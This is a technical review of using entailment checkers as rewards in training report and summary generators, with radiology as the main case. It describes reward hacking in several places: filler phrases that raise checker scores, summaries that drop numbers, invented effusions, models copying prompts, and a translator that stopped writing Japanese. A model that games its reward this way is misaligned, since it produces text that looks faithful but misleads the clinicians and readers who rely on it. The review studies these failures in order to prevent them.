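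A highly accurate entailment check can also miss faults other than false statements. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained sets of 25 NLI models at each of three sizes, with average accuracy between 87% and 91% on ordinary test pairs. When the researchers used such models to reward news summaries, the summaries quickly became shorter and contained fewer numbers.

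### Shortcuts in the wording

NLI models can score well on standard tests without capturing what the sentences mean. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested whether models label a hypothesis as entailed just because its words occur in the premise. They built 30,000 sentence pairs from templates, and this shortcut gives the wrong answer in half of them.

| Shortcut | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
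|---|---|---|
| All the words occur in the premise | The doctors visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| The words occur next to each other | The senator near the lawyer danced. | The lawyer danced. |
| The words form a complete clause | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. | The actor slept. |

Four models that did well on MNLI, a standard NLI test, scored below 10% on most types of misleading sentence pair, where guessing would score 50%. BERT, the strongest of the four, was never right when the two sentences differed only in who did what to whom. Pasunuru and Bansal used another of the four, decomposable attention, in their rewards, and it can't take word order into account.

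The training data encouraged the shortcut. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 examples in MNLI's training set where shared words point to the right answer and only 261 where they mislead. Ordinary training on this data still produces the weakness. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT scored 84.6% on MNLI but 9.5% on misleading pairs like those in the top row. A method that finds such shortcuts and trains against them raised the score on misleading pairs to 54%, about chance, and the result varied widely between training runs.

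In a radiology report, "The edema has resolved and the effusion persists" shares every word with "The effusion has resolved and the edema persists". A checker that relies on shared words would accept either as support for the other.

A model can sometimes guess the label from the hypothesis alone. In standard training sets, "not" occurs often in contradictions, so a model can learn to answer "contradiction" whenever it sees the word. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) reports that classifiers that never see the premise reach 86% to 96% accuracy on NLI data written by language models. A model given both sentences may still use the premise. But developers now often train checkers on text from language models, and if a checker learns such clues, a generator could earn reward through phrasing unrelated to the source.

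Large language models depend less on a single shortcut, but they can still score well above chance without the full meaning. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) deleted the nouns from test pairs, which often left them making no sense. On MNLI, GPT-4o kept 56% of its margin over chance, for an accuracy of about 60%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 49% of its margin. On ANLI, a harder test, both models kept about a quarter.

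Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, showed that adding empty phrases to a summary can raise its score. They looked for phrases common in highly rated summaries and found "the document discusses". This phrase and a similar one add no information about the source, but they raised the average scores of several checkers by 0.10 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, about as much as correcting a factual error did. In one example, chosen because the increase was large, adding such a phrase raised MiniCheck's score for a claim that water has "structural memory" from 0.005 to 0.49.

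Ramprasad and Wallace added these phrases by hand and did not train a generator, but a policy that produced such a phrase during training would learn to repeat it. The phrases barely changed the scores from a checker made by prompting GPT-4o-mini.

### Negation, numbers, long documents and outside knowledge

Negation matters more in X-ray reports than in most text because many of their sentences rule out a disease. Ramprasad and Wallace found that MiniCheck often gave a sentence a lower score when it was rephrased with a negation, even though its meaning hadn't changed, as when "mistakenly believed" became "did not realize".

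Newer models still have trouble with negation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, questions and then negated versions that called for different answers. The models changed their answers only 29% to 63% of the time. Because this test measured question answering rather than entailment, it doesn't give an error rate for entailment checkers.

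Numbers cause trouble for a similar reason. "A 4 mm nodule" and "a 4 cm nodule" differ by one letter, but the second nodule is ten times as wide. A checker that depends on overlap has little evidence to tell them apart. A generator can avoid the risk by leaving the measurement out, as the summarisers in Eisenstein and colleagues' study did.

Most NLI training data consists of single sentences, while a checker may have to use a whole article or patient record. Developers often compare each generated sentence with one source sentence at a time, which fails when the support is spread across several sentences. If one sentence states that a patient had surgery on Monday and another that the fever began two days later, neither alone entails that the fever began on Wednesday.

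Checkers based on large language models handle long texts better, but they can use knowledge that isn't in the source. Ramprasad and Wallace gave GPT-4o-mini altered encyclopedia articles that contradicted well-known facts. It scored an unsupported but correct summary above a supported one in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% for unaltered articles. A medical checker could make the same mistake by accepting a claim of an effusion because the report describes heart failure, which often causes one.

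*FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares checkers on 12 tests. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported statements. The last column gives the scores on a test that requires combining several facts.

| Checker | Average of 12 tests | Claims that combine several facts |
|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 75.6 | 73.3 |
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | 73.6 |
| MiniCheck | 80.7 | 74.9 |
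| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 | 82.9 |
| FaithLens | 86.4 | 82.9 |

FaithLens has 8 billion parameters and costs less than a hundredth as much to run as GPT-5.2, so a checker of this quality is now cheap enough to use as a reward. FaithLens is clearly better than the older checkers, including on claims that combine facts. But none of these tests used text from a generator trained to satisfy the checker, so the scores are best seen as an upper limit on how well it would do in training.

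### When the reference is wrong

Even a perfect checker would give wrong rewards if the references contained errors. The labels that developers use to measure the checker can also be wrong. Si and colleagues, who used a cleaned version of their tests, cite an earlier finding that 9.1% of the items in the original versions were ambiguous and 6.6% had the wrong label. A perfect checker would score about 93% on a test with that many wrong labels, and a checker that had learned the annotators' mistakes could score higher.

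Errors in the references do the most harm when they are consistent. If radiologists at one hospital seldom mention old rib fractures, a generator that reports them correctly loses reward nearly every time and learns to leave them out. Testing it on other reports from the same hospital would not reveal the problem, because those reports usually omit the fractures too.

### A checklist trained to satisfy a checker

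*Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph Report Checking* (Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) takes the closest look at a checker used as both reward and measure in radiology. Its system checks sentences from existing reports rather than writing new ones. A checklist model sees an X-ray and fills in a checklist of 12 findings, marking each as present or absent and adding a short note. A separate checking model then sees the checklist and one sentence from a report, but not the X-ray, and decides whether the checklist supports the sentence.

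Only the checklist model learns. Its reward is 1 if the checking model's verdict is correct and 0 if not, and GRPO compares 16 checklists for each X-ray. The checklist model doesn't receive the sentence, so it can't tailor its checklist to that sentence.

A checking model could look accurate by accepting every plausible sentence, so the researchers used matched pairs. They might take the sentence "No pleural effusion" from one patient's report and find a second patient whose labels match on the other 11 findings but include an effusion. The sentence is correct for the first X-ray and incorrect for the second. Their main measure is

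discrimination = correct sentences accepted (%) − incorrect sentences accepted (%)

A checklist that is the same for both X-rays leads to the same verdict on both, so it scores zero. A program extracted the labels from the written reports, and no radiologist confirmed them.

Vosoughi and colleagues trained the checklist model with three random seeds and assessed its output with three checkers. The training checker had supplied the reward. The independent checker, MedGemma, is a medical model from another family. The third checker is a simple rule that compares the mark for the finding with the sentence and counts an unmentioned finding as absent. The results below are averages of the three runs on 273 pairs from patients outside the training data.

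| Checker | Correct sentences accepted, before and after training | Incorrect sentences accepted, before and after training | Gain in discrimination (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 59.3%, 62.0% | 56.0%, 46.1% | 12.6 |
| Independent checker | 64.1%, 60.7% | 61.9%, 46.7% | 11.8 |
| Training checker | 50.9%, 44.1% | 46.9%, 33.5% | 6.6 |

All three showed a gain, but the share of correct sentences accepted rose only with the rule. With the training checker, the shares of correct and incorrect sentences accepted both fell, and the gain came from a larger fall among the incorrect ones.

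Vosoughi and colleagues define a false alarm as a correct sentence that the checker rejects. They decided in advance that, for the two checkers not used in training, they wanted to rule out a rise in false alarms of more than 5 percentage points. One of these checkers, the rule, met this criterion. The independent checker did not, because its false alarms rose by 3.4 points and the upper bound on the rise was 8.8. The researchers therefore classify the outcome as a trade-off, not a success.

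The improvement was real in that the trained checklists contain information about the particular X-ray. When they were shuffled among X-rays with the same kind of sentence, the rule's discrimination fell in every one of 200 shuffles for each run. But the system is still weak, because the independent checker accepts almost half of the incorrect sentences after training. A simpler method, in which the model considers the sentence, then the X-ray, and reasons before answering, had better discrimination and far fewer false alarms than the trained checklists.

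The checking models account for part of the weakness. On a separate development set of pairs, the researchers wrote checklists directly from the labels. The rule then scored a perfect 100 points for discrimination, but the training checker scored only 68.5 and the independent checker 53.4. Many report sentences mention a size or location that a list of present and absent findings doesn't contain, and the two models handle such details differently.

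### Does an unmentioned finding count as absent?

The checklist model's gain was smallest on the training checker. This is surprising, because the gain should have been largest there if the model had mainly learned to exploit that checker. The result is partly due to how each checker treats findings that the checklist leaves out.

During training, a program rewrote every checklist in a fixed order and entered unmentioned findings as absent. For the results above, the checkers saw the checklists as the model had written them, with the gaps. The three trained models mentioned 7.6, 10.7 and 11.9 of the 12 findings on average. Vosoughi and colleagues then had the two checking models assess the same checklists in both formats:

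| Pairs and checker | Gain with the gaps left in (points) | Gain in the training format (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Development pairs, training checker | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Development pairs, independent checker | 7.0 | 3.1 |
| New patients, training checker | 6.4 | 11.2 |
| New patients, independent checker | 12.5 | 9.6 |

The measured gains moved in opposite directions, although the checklist model was the same throughout. On the development pairs, neither change is clearly different from zero on its own, but the 6.2-point difference between them is (95% interval 2.0 to 10.5). Entering the absences accounts for most of that difference. On new patients the difference was 7.7 points, though the researchers chose that comparison only after seeing the first results.

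They also gave the checklists to six other checking models. The next table covers sentences, such as "No pleural effusion", that deny a finding the checklist doesn't mention.

| Checking model | Correct denials accepted, gap left in | Incorrect denials accepted, gap left in | Correct denials accepted, absence entered | Incorrect denials accepted, absence entered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.0% | 1.3% | 80.0% | 74.7% |
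| Qwen3-VL-30B | 40.0% | 44.3% | 99.0% | 96.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 45.0% | 49.4% | 97.0% | 89.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.0% | 54.4% | 99.0% | 96.2% |
| Training checker | 64.0% | 65.8% | 99.0% | 97.5% |
| MedGemma-4B | 79.0% | 71.8% | 99.0% | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 91.0% | 79.7% | 100.0% | 97.5% |
| Phi-4-mini | 97.0% | 83.5% | 99.0% | 97.5% |

When the checklist doesn't record absences, the rate at which models accept a correct denial ranges from 1% to 97%. Each model accepts correct and incorrect denials at fairly similar rates, because the checklist does little to distinguish them. If a model treats anything unlisted as absent, it misses errors; otherwise, it raises false alarms. Recording the absences makes the models agree, but mostly because they then accept nearly every denial, including the incorrect ones.

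For a radiologist, not mentioning an effusion is different from ruling one out. Many of the scores described earlier, including the reward Liu and colleagues designed, do not reflect this difference.

Vosoughi and colleagues tried an obvious remedy, which was to instruct both checkers that any unlisted finding is absent. The training checker partly followed the instruction, but MedGemma showed no clear response, and the two still differed by 7.4 points on the development pairs. In another test, they asked both models to quote the checklist entry behind each verdict. When there was no such entry, the training checker usually reported that, but MedGemma never did. In 42% of these cases on the development pairs, MedGemma quoted the sentence it was supposed to be checking.

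*Not What You Meant* (Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem with logic puzzles whose instructions specify how to interpret negation. The best open model was right 59% to 74% of the time, depending on the interpretation, while two frontier models got every answer right on the main test set. So the strongest models can follow such a rule in short puzzles, but the smaller models that developers often use as checkers can't do so reliably.

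Penalising omissions from the checklist did not solve the problem either. In a follow-up, Vosoughi and colleagues subtracted up to 0.25 from the reward according to the share of findings left out. All three newly trained models then listed all 12 findings, but discrimination did not improve. The effect of format may be specific to this kind of task. In a similar test with objects in everyday photographs, the two checkers did not differ noticeably, but the models described those photographs so accurately that there was little room for a difference.

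### More effusions found, and more invented

The average gain combines very different results for different findings. Among X-rays whose labels included an effusion, the share in which the checklist model marked one rose from 7% before training to 67% after, but it also rose from 1% to 47% among X-rays without an effusion. These figures are averages over the three runs on the development pairs.

Discrimination for effusions therefore rose from 6 to 20 points while the model began to invent them in nearly half of the X-rays that had none. In the matched pairs, where half of the X-rays show an effusion, the reporting ratio rose from 0.08 to 1.14. In a hospital where 20% of X-rays show one, the same rates would give

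reporting ratio = (0.2 × 0.67 + 0.8 × 0.47) / 0.2 = 2.55

and about three out of four reported effusions would be false. The exact rates might not carry over, because the researchers selected the pairs, but a test on balanced pairs clearly makes over-reporting look milder than it would be in use.

The balanced pairs probably also contributed to the over-reporting. An effusion was present in about half of the training pairs, so marking one often was a reasonable strategy. The balanced training set used for OraPO had the same drawback. The instructions told the model to mark a finding as absent when in doubt, but training largely overrode them.

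False marks for consolidation fell from 82% to 39%, and those for edema fell from 70% to 48%. Two of the three trained models marked an enlarged heart on every X-ray. All three almost never marked a fracture or a collapsed lung caused by air in the chest (pneumothorax). For these two findings, the 16 checklists nearly always earned the same reward, which gives GRPO nothing to learn from.

The study has limits. Its X-rays all come from one collection. A second checklist model trained in the same way showed no detectable gain and ended up listing a single finding. Some effusions counted as invented may be real ones that the radiologist didn't mention.

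### How to test a claimed gain

The first step is to save the generated texts from before and after training and score both sets with a checker that played no part in training. This checker should come from a different model family and have different training data. A larger model of the same kind is not enough. In Vosoughi and colleagues' study, a checker from the same family as the training checker, with about four times as many parameters, responded to the change of format almost exactly as the training checker did. Eisenstein and colleagues found that a large evaluator trained on the same data as their reward models overstated the gains in chatbot answers and summaries of Reddit posts. Scoring with a separate language model revealed more reward hacking.

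At least one measure should work differently from the entailment checker, so that it doesn't share the checker's mistakes. For X-ray reports, this measure could compare findings by fixed rules. Developers should also state whether an unmentioned finding counts as absent and, if the choice matters, publish the results under both conventions. This takes little extra work, since Vosoughi and colleagues rescored the saved checklists in only minutes per checker.

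Another easy test is to have the checker score each report against a different patient's reference. The score should drop sharply. If most of the gain from training remains, the generator has learned wording that passes whatever the reference contains.

A single score such as F1 can hide a shift from missed findings to invented ones, so the results need to include both precision and recall. The most useful table gives three counts for each finding, before and after training: the number in the references, the number the generator reports, and the number that match. Readers can calculate precision, recall and the reporting ratio from these counts. The effusion figures show why the test set should have the same mix of healthy and sick patients as the hospital.

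Developers should publish the length of the texts too. Average length can stay the same while filler replaces useful details, so they should also count measurements, locations and repeated sentences.

The last test is to have experts assess the text without knowing which version of the model produced it. Automatic scores can't replace this. The NLI model that Miura and colleagues used classified only 77.8% of radiology sentence pairs correctly, and the checker that Roit and colleagues used accepted 38 percentage points more of the trained summaries than people did. Radiologists should compare each report with the X-ray itself and mark every false and missed finding. If they only choose the report they prefer or the one closer to the reference, the result won't show whether over-reporting has fallen.

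Such a study also needs enough reports. Suppose the share of reports with a serious invented finding falls from 20% to 15% after a change to the reward. Detecting that difference with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 900 reports from each version of the generator. The number can be smaller if both versions describe the same X-rays, but the 100 cases common in this field are enough to detect only much larger differences.

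## How should the check be combined with the main reward, and what else limits over-optimisation?

Developers usually add the entailment score to the main reward, so a text that fails the check can make up for it by scoring well elsewhere. Multiplying the two scores, or giving no reward to a text that fails, makes this harder, but a strict pass mark can fail every text and leave the model with nothing to learn from. Developers can also set a target for the entailment score and have the training algorithm adjust the check's weight to meet it. None of these methods corrects errors that the check can't detect, so developers also need other controls.

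### Four ways to combine two scores

Suppose a generator writes two reports for the same X-ray, one accurate and one inflated. The accurate report scores 0.5 on matching the reference's findings and 1.0 on entailment. The inflated report names more findings and scores 0.9 on matching but 0.5 on entailment.

| Method | Reward | Accurate report | Inflated report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, entailment weight 0.3 | 0.7 × matching + 0.3 × entailment | 0.65 | 0.78 |
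| Weighted sum, entailment weight 0.5 | 0.5 × matching + 0.5 × entailment | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Product | matching × entailment | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Gate at 0.8 | matching if entailment is at least 0.8, otherwise 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Constraint with multiplier μ | matching + μ × (entailment − 0.8) | 0.5 + 0.2μ | 0.9 − 0.3μ |

With an entailment weight of w, the weighted sum is 0.5 + 0.5w for the accurate report and 0.9 − 0.4w for the inflated one. The inflated report scores higher whenever w is below 0.4 / 0.9, or about 0.44. The weight needed to prevent this depends on how much a generator can gain by inflating its reports, which developers don't know in advance.

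Multiplying the scores avoids having to choose a weight, but a high score on one can still make up for a low score on the other. The inflated report gets the lower reward because its matching score is 1.8 times the other report's, while its entailment score is half the other's. If its entailment score were 0.6, its product would be 0.54 and it would get the higher reward. The gate prevents this below the pass mark, but differences in entailment above the mark don't affect the reward.

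Under the constraint, the multiplier μ rises while the policy's average entailment is below 0.8 and falls while it is above. Once μ exceeds 0.8, the accurate report gets a higher reward than the inflated one. However, a policy that writes 60% accurate reports and 40% inflated ones averages exactly 0.8, which satisfies the constraint. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) limits how often a failure occurs instead of constraining an average score. A developer could require, for example, that no more than 5% of reports score below 0.8 on entailment.

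### Sums, products and gates in training

The clearest comparison of adding and multiplying reward terms comes from work on length. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, wanted language models to give good answers without padding. When they added a length term to the reward, the answers quickly became shorter and worse at every weight they tried. An entailment term has a similar weakness, because a very short text can satisfy it too.

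Quality held up when they used a product instead:

reward = quality / (1 + α × length ÷ average length in the group)

With α at 0.33, an answer twice the average length needs a quality score about 25% higher to earn the same reward as one of average length. With the length factor, Qwen3-8B's score on a chat test rose from 77.2 to 92.8, while the average length of its answers barely changed, from 1,171 to 1,178 tokens. Without the factor, the score reached 90.6 and the average length doubled to 2,343 tokens.

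Multiplying rewards gives a weak signal when one of them is low. If matching is 0.9, raising entailment from 0.5 to 1.0 adds 0.45 to the reward, but if matching is 0.1, it adds only 0.05. *AP-GRPO* (2026), a method for reconstructing disordered speech, addresses this by taking logarithms, so that doubling entailment adds 0.69 in both cases.

If every sampled text fails the gate, all the rewards are zero and GRPO has no signal to learn from, as happened with OraPO's all-zero groups. A group of eight contains no passing text 43% of the time if 10% of the generator's texts pass, and 85% of the time if 2% pass. A gate also gives no credit for raising a score from 0.10 to 0.79 if the text still fails, and a correct text that the checker wrongly rejects loses its whole reward.

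Some developers therefore use a less strict gate. *LazyMem* (2026), which trains a memory system for AI agents, gives zero reward only to content that is completely unfaithful to its source. Partly faithful content passes but earns a lower score. Training also begins with simpler rewards and adds the quality reward once most outputs have the right format.

Gates can also work in the other direction, so that a text earns credit for good supporting evidence only if its answer is right. In *StructReward* (2026), a wrong answer earns nothing for correct intermediate steps. *What Broke & Why* (2026) uses a smooth version, which multiplies a bonus for grounding and other good behaviour by a factor that depends on the answer's F1. The factor is 0.05 at an F1 of 0.1, 0.31 at 0.5 and 0.73 at 1.0. Because it rises almost linearly, the gate works more like multiplying the bonus by F1 than like requiring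 a minimum F1.

Scoring each sentence separately is another way to provide more feedback. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) adds the average factuality of a model's reasoning steps to the reward for a correct answer. But with such a sum, the model can again raise its reward by writing correct sentences that add no information. This happened in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), where each sentence earned +1 if the source supported it and −1 if not, and the researchers had to add a penalty for uninformative sentences.

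The weight on a faithfulness term can matter even when the reward also includes a faithfulness gate. *MedAgent-R1* (2026), which trains a model to answer medical questions from evidence, uses both. Raising the weight from 0 to 0.5, which also switched on the gate, increased the faithfulness score from 58.7 to 82.6 and accuracy from 74.6% to 75.1%. At a weight of 1.0, faithfulness reached 86.2, but the model began to hedge and accuracy fell to 74.1%.

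### When the reward with the larger spread dominates

In GRPO, the weights that developers choose may not be the weights that matter in training. GRPO normally adds the rewards first and then compares each total with the group's average. A reward that varies little within the group hardly affects this comparison. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove that for uncorrelated rewards and large groups

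correlation of a reward with the advantage = its standard deviation / standard deviation of the total

Suppose the matching scores in a group have a standard deviation of 0.05 and the entailment scores have a standard deviation of 0.40. The total then has a standard deviation of 0.403. The advantage has a correlation of 0.12 with the matching score and 0.99 with the entailment score, even though both scores have the same nominal weight.

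Ichihara and colleagues saw this happen when they rewarded English-to-Japanese translations for accuracy and readability. The readability scores varied more than the accuracy scores. One model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. An English sentence scored 0.99 for readability and still scored 0.57 for accuracy. Over the whole test, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 and accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. A separate model judge preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's only 35.6% of the time.

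The remedy is to normalise each reward separately and then add the results:

advantage = w₁ × (r₁ − mean₁) / sd₁ + w₂ × (r₂ − mean₂) / sd₂

With this change, the same translator scored 0.66 for accuracy and 0.69 for readability, and the judge preferred its translations 68.8% of the time. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula and then normalises again across the whole training batch.

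They also point out that ordinary GRPO loses information. Suppose a text can earn one point for accuracy and one for format. In a group of two where one text earns nothing, the other gets the same advantage whether it earns one point or both. Normalising each reward separately doubles the advantage of a text that earns both. In a test of calling software tools, separate normalisation raised a small model's accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and its share of correctly formatted outputs from 76.3% to 80.7%. When they instead only dropped GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the model never learned the required format.

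If the two X-ray reports in the worked example form a group, each is exactly one standard deviation from the average on both scores, so equal weights produce a tie under separate normalisation. The accurate report then needs an entailment weight above 0.50 to win, compared with 0.44 without separate normalisation. The method can also magnify noise. If every report in a group scores between 0.97 and 0.99 on entailment, those small differences get as much weight as a large difference in matching.

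Normalisation doesn't stop a model from pursuing the easier reward first. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained models on competition mathematics with one reward for correct answers and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. The models quickly learned to be brief, and accuracy suffered at first. Cutting the length reward's weight to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better, as these results for a 7-billion-parameter model show:

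| Length reward | Training method | Correct answers (%) | Answers over the limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 55.4 | 85.6 |
| For any short answer | GRPO | 50.2 | 2.1 |
| For any short answer | GDPO | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| Only for correct short answers | GRPO | 53.3 | 29.2 |
| Only for correct short answers | GDPO | 57.7 | 12.3 |

With both changes, accuracy rose above its starting level, although more answers broke the limit. Entailment is also often the easier reward, so a similar gate might help, but these experiments didn't include an entailment check.

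### Letting training adjust the weights

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) learn the reward weights during training and also prevent training from pushing a reward too far. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward was the overlap score METEOR, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent as a human reply, such as asking a question. They measured true quality by averaging six other automatic scores for wording and variety.

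Their method first finds the value of each reward at which quality peaks, called its proxy point, and then trains the policy to reach those values:

1. Train on each reward alone, with no KL penalty, and record both rewards and the quality score along the way.
2. Fit a surface that predicts quality from the two rewards. Its highest point gives a target for each reward.
3. Start again from the original model and give each reward an adjustable weight, or multiplier.
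4. Sample replies and compute a separate advantage for each reward and for staying close to the original model.
5. Combine the advantages using the current weights, and update the policy.
6. Raise a reward's weight if its average is below the target, and lower it if the average is above.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6.

With w₁ and w₂ as the current weights, the combined advantage in step 5 is

(2 − w₁ − w₂) × advantage for staying close + w₁ × advantage on reward 1 + w₂ × advantage on reward 2

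In one version, each reward must reach at least its target, and the weights lie between 0 and 1. In another, each reward must equal its target, so the weights can fall to −1 and training lowers a reward that exceeds its target.

Both versions achieved higher quality than ordinary training with fixed weights, even though the researchers had tuned those weights over ten runs. The version with exact targets was slightly better at the end and stayed more stable than ordinary training when both ran three times as long. A third version, which maximised the rewards but capped them at their targets, was less stable and performed worse.

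Setting the targets 10% lower made quality rise faster at first but level off sooner, and setting them 10% higher also reduced quality. Targets from the joint surface worked better than targets found for each reward separately, because the two rewards are correlated. Moskovitz and colleagues also searched for targets during a single run of twice the usual length. This saved computation, but the target it found sometimes wasn't the best.

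These results don't show that people would prefer the replies. Moskovitz and colleagues chose the quality score because it rises and then falls as each reward grows, not because it matches human preferences. The method also needs some measure of true quality to find the targets, and they tested it with only two rewards on one task.

Moskovitz and colleagues note that their type of training guarantees good behaviour only for the average of the policies it passes through, not for the final one. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) offers a method with a guarantee for the final policy. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) rebuilt the constrained method with a language-model reward and found that the weights adjusted too slowly, staying high after the policy had met its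 target. It fixed this by changing how the method limits the weights.

Girgis and colleagues adapted the idea to GRPO. If a developer combines the rewards before normalising them, raising one multiplier also changes the influence of all the other rewards, because they are all divided by the same standard deviation. Girgis and colleagues therefore normalise each reward separately before combining them. In tests on a simple grid world, simulated driving and mathematics, the policies kept to their limits better, and task performance stayed level or improved.

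A constraint could also target over-reporting directly. A single report can't show whether a generator over-reports in general, but training can track the reporting ratio over many reports. It could penalise each reported finding and increase the penalty while the ratio is above its target. The developer would choose the target, which need not be 1. In Chen, Jin and colleagues' precision–recall generator, the user sets a weight instead of a target, and the ratio depends on that weight.

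### Which failures other controls address

A proxy reward can fail in three ways. It can have the wrong target, as when F1 makes it worthwhile to report findings that are probably absent. It can be noisy and score some texts too high. Or the generator can drift during training from sensible text into strange wording that the reward can't score reliably.

| Control | Wrong target | Noisy score | Drift from sensible text |
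|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment check | Helps only with errors that the main reward misses and the check detects | Adds errors of its own | Little help |
| KL penalty | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Helps, unless errors are heavy-tailed |
| Early stopping | Limits the damage if a separate measure shows when to stop | Same | Same |
| Ensemble of reward models | No help if all have the same target | Helps if their errors differ | Helps only if they disagree about strange text |
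| Reward shaping | No help | Limits the gain from extreme scores | Little help |
| Retraining the reward | Helps only if the new labels measure the right thing | Helps | Helps with the kinds of text in the new data |

The check could correct Miura and colleagues' entity match, which gave credit for contradictions, but not OraPO's F-score, which set the penalty for a false finding.

A KL penalty and early stopping limit how far a faulty reward can move the policy, but they don't correct the reward. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting model than best-of-n sampling does for the same amount of optimisation, so a KL limit that suits one method may not suit another. The penalty can also leave loopholes open, such as the refusals and empty sentences in Pham and colleagues' 2026 experiment.

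Moskovitz and colleagues point out that with several rewards, there may be no single right time for early stopping, because each reward can stop being useful at a different point.

**Ensembles.** An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, for example by taking their average or median. Suppose five checkers each wrongly accept 20% of false statements. If their errors are independent, a majority will accept only 5.8% of false statements. If they all accept the same false statements, the majority will still accept 20%.

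*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found ensembles effective when a larger model was used in place of human judgement. Eisenstein and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion using human preference data and real NLI models. They built ensembles of five reward models, which either shared their pretraining (initial training on general text) or were pretrained separately. In one test, they used a single reward model or an ensemble to choose the best of several summaries of Reddit posts. A larger reward model scored the single model's choice higher than an ordinary summary 85.3% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for the ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for the one with separate pretraining.

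For news summaries with an NLI reward, ensembles helped only slightly, and separate pretraining made little difference. Every member rewarded short summaries with few numbers, so the ensemble did too. Other shared errors also survived:

| Task | Change during training with an ensemble |
|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | Twice the length, and twice as long a sequence shared with the source |
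| Chatbot answers | Lists in about half of answers, compared with about 8% in the preference data |

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training leads the policy to produce unfamiliar text, on which all the reward models make the same mistake. In Vosoughi and colleagues' 2026 study, checkers from the same model family responded alike, which also suggests that similar models are poor safeguards against one another's mistakes.

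**Reward shaping.** Shaping changes the scale of the reward so that very high scores bring little extra benefit. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) compares each text's score with the score of a reference answer:

shaped reward = 1 / (1 + e^−(score − reference score))

A text that matches the reference answer's score gets 0.50. A lead of 2 points gives 0.88, a lead of 4 gives 0.98, and a lead of 10 gives no more than 1. This reduces the reward for extreme scores, but it doesn't correct a scorer that favours the wrong feature. When Li, Lou and colleagues used this shaping in their chat experiments without their length factor, answers still doubled in length. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can also undo some of the flattening. F1 and entailment probabilities already lie between 0 and 1, so shaping helps them less.

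Developers can have people judge the policy's new outputs and retrain the reward model on those judgements. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that over-optimisation tends to decrease from round to round, but each round also tends to bring smaller gains. Restarting each round from the original policy was reliable, though it limited how far the policy could develop. Policies that started from other points often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

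A handcrafted reward has nothing to retrain, so developers have to rewrite its rules when a new fault appears. *An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control* (2026) describes this process for a reward from HHEM, a model that checks whether a source supports a summary. The language model began copying the prompt word for word, and the developers added penalties in successive versions. The final model's rate of unsupported content was only 0.6%, but that figure comes from HHEM, which also supplied the training reward.
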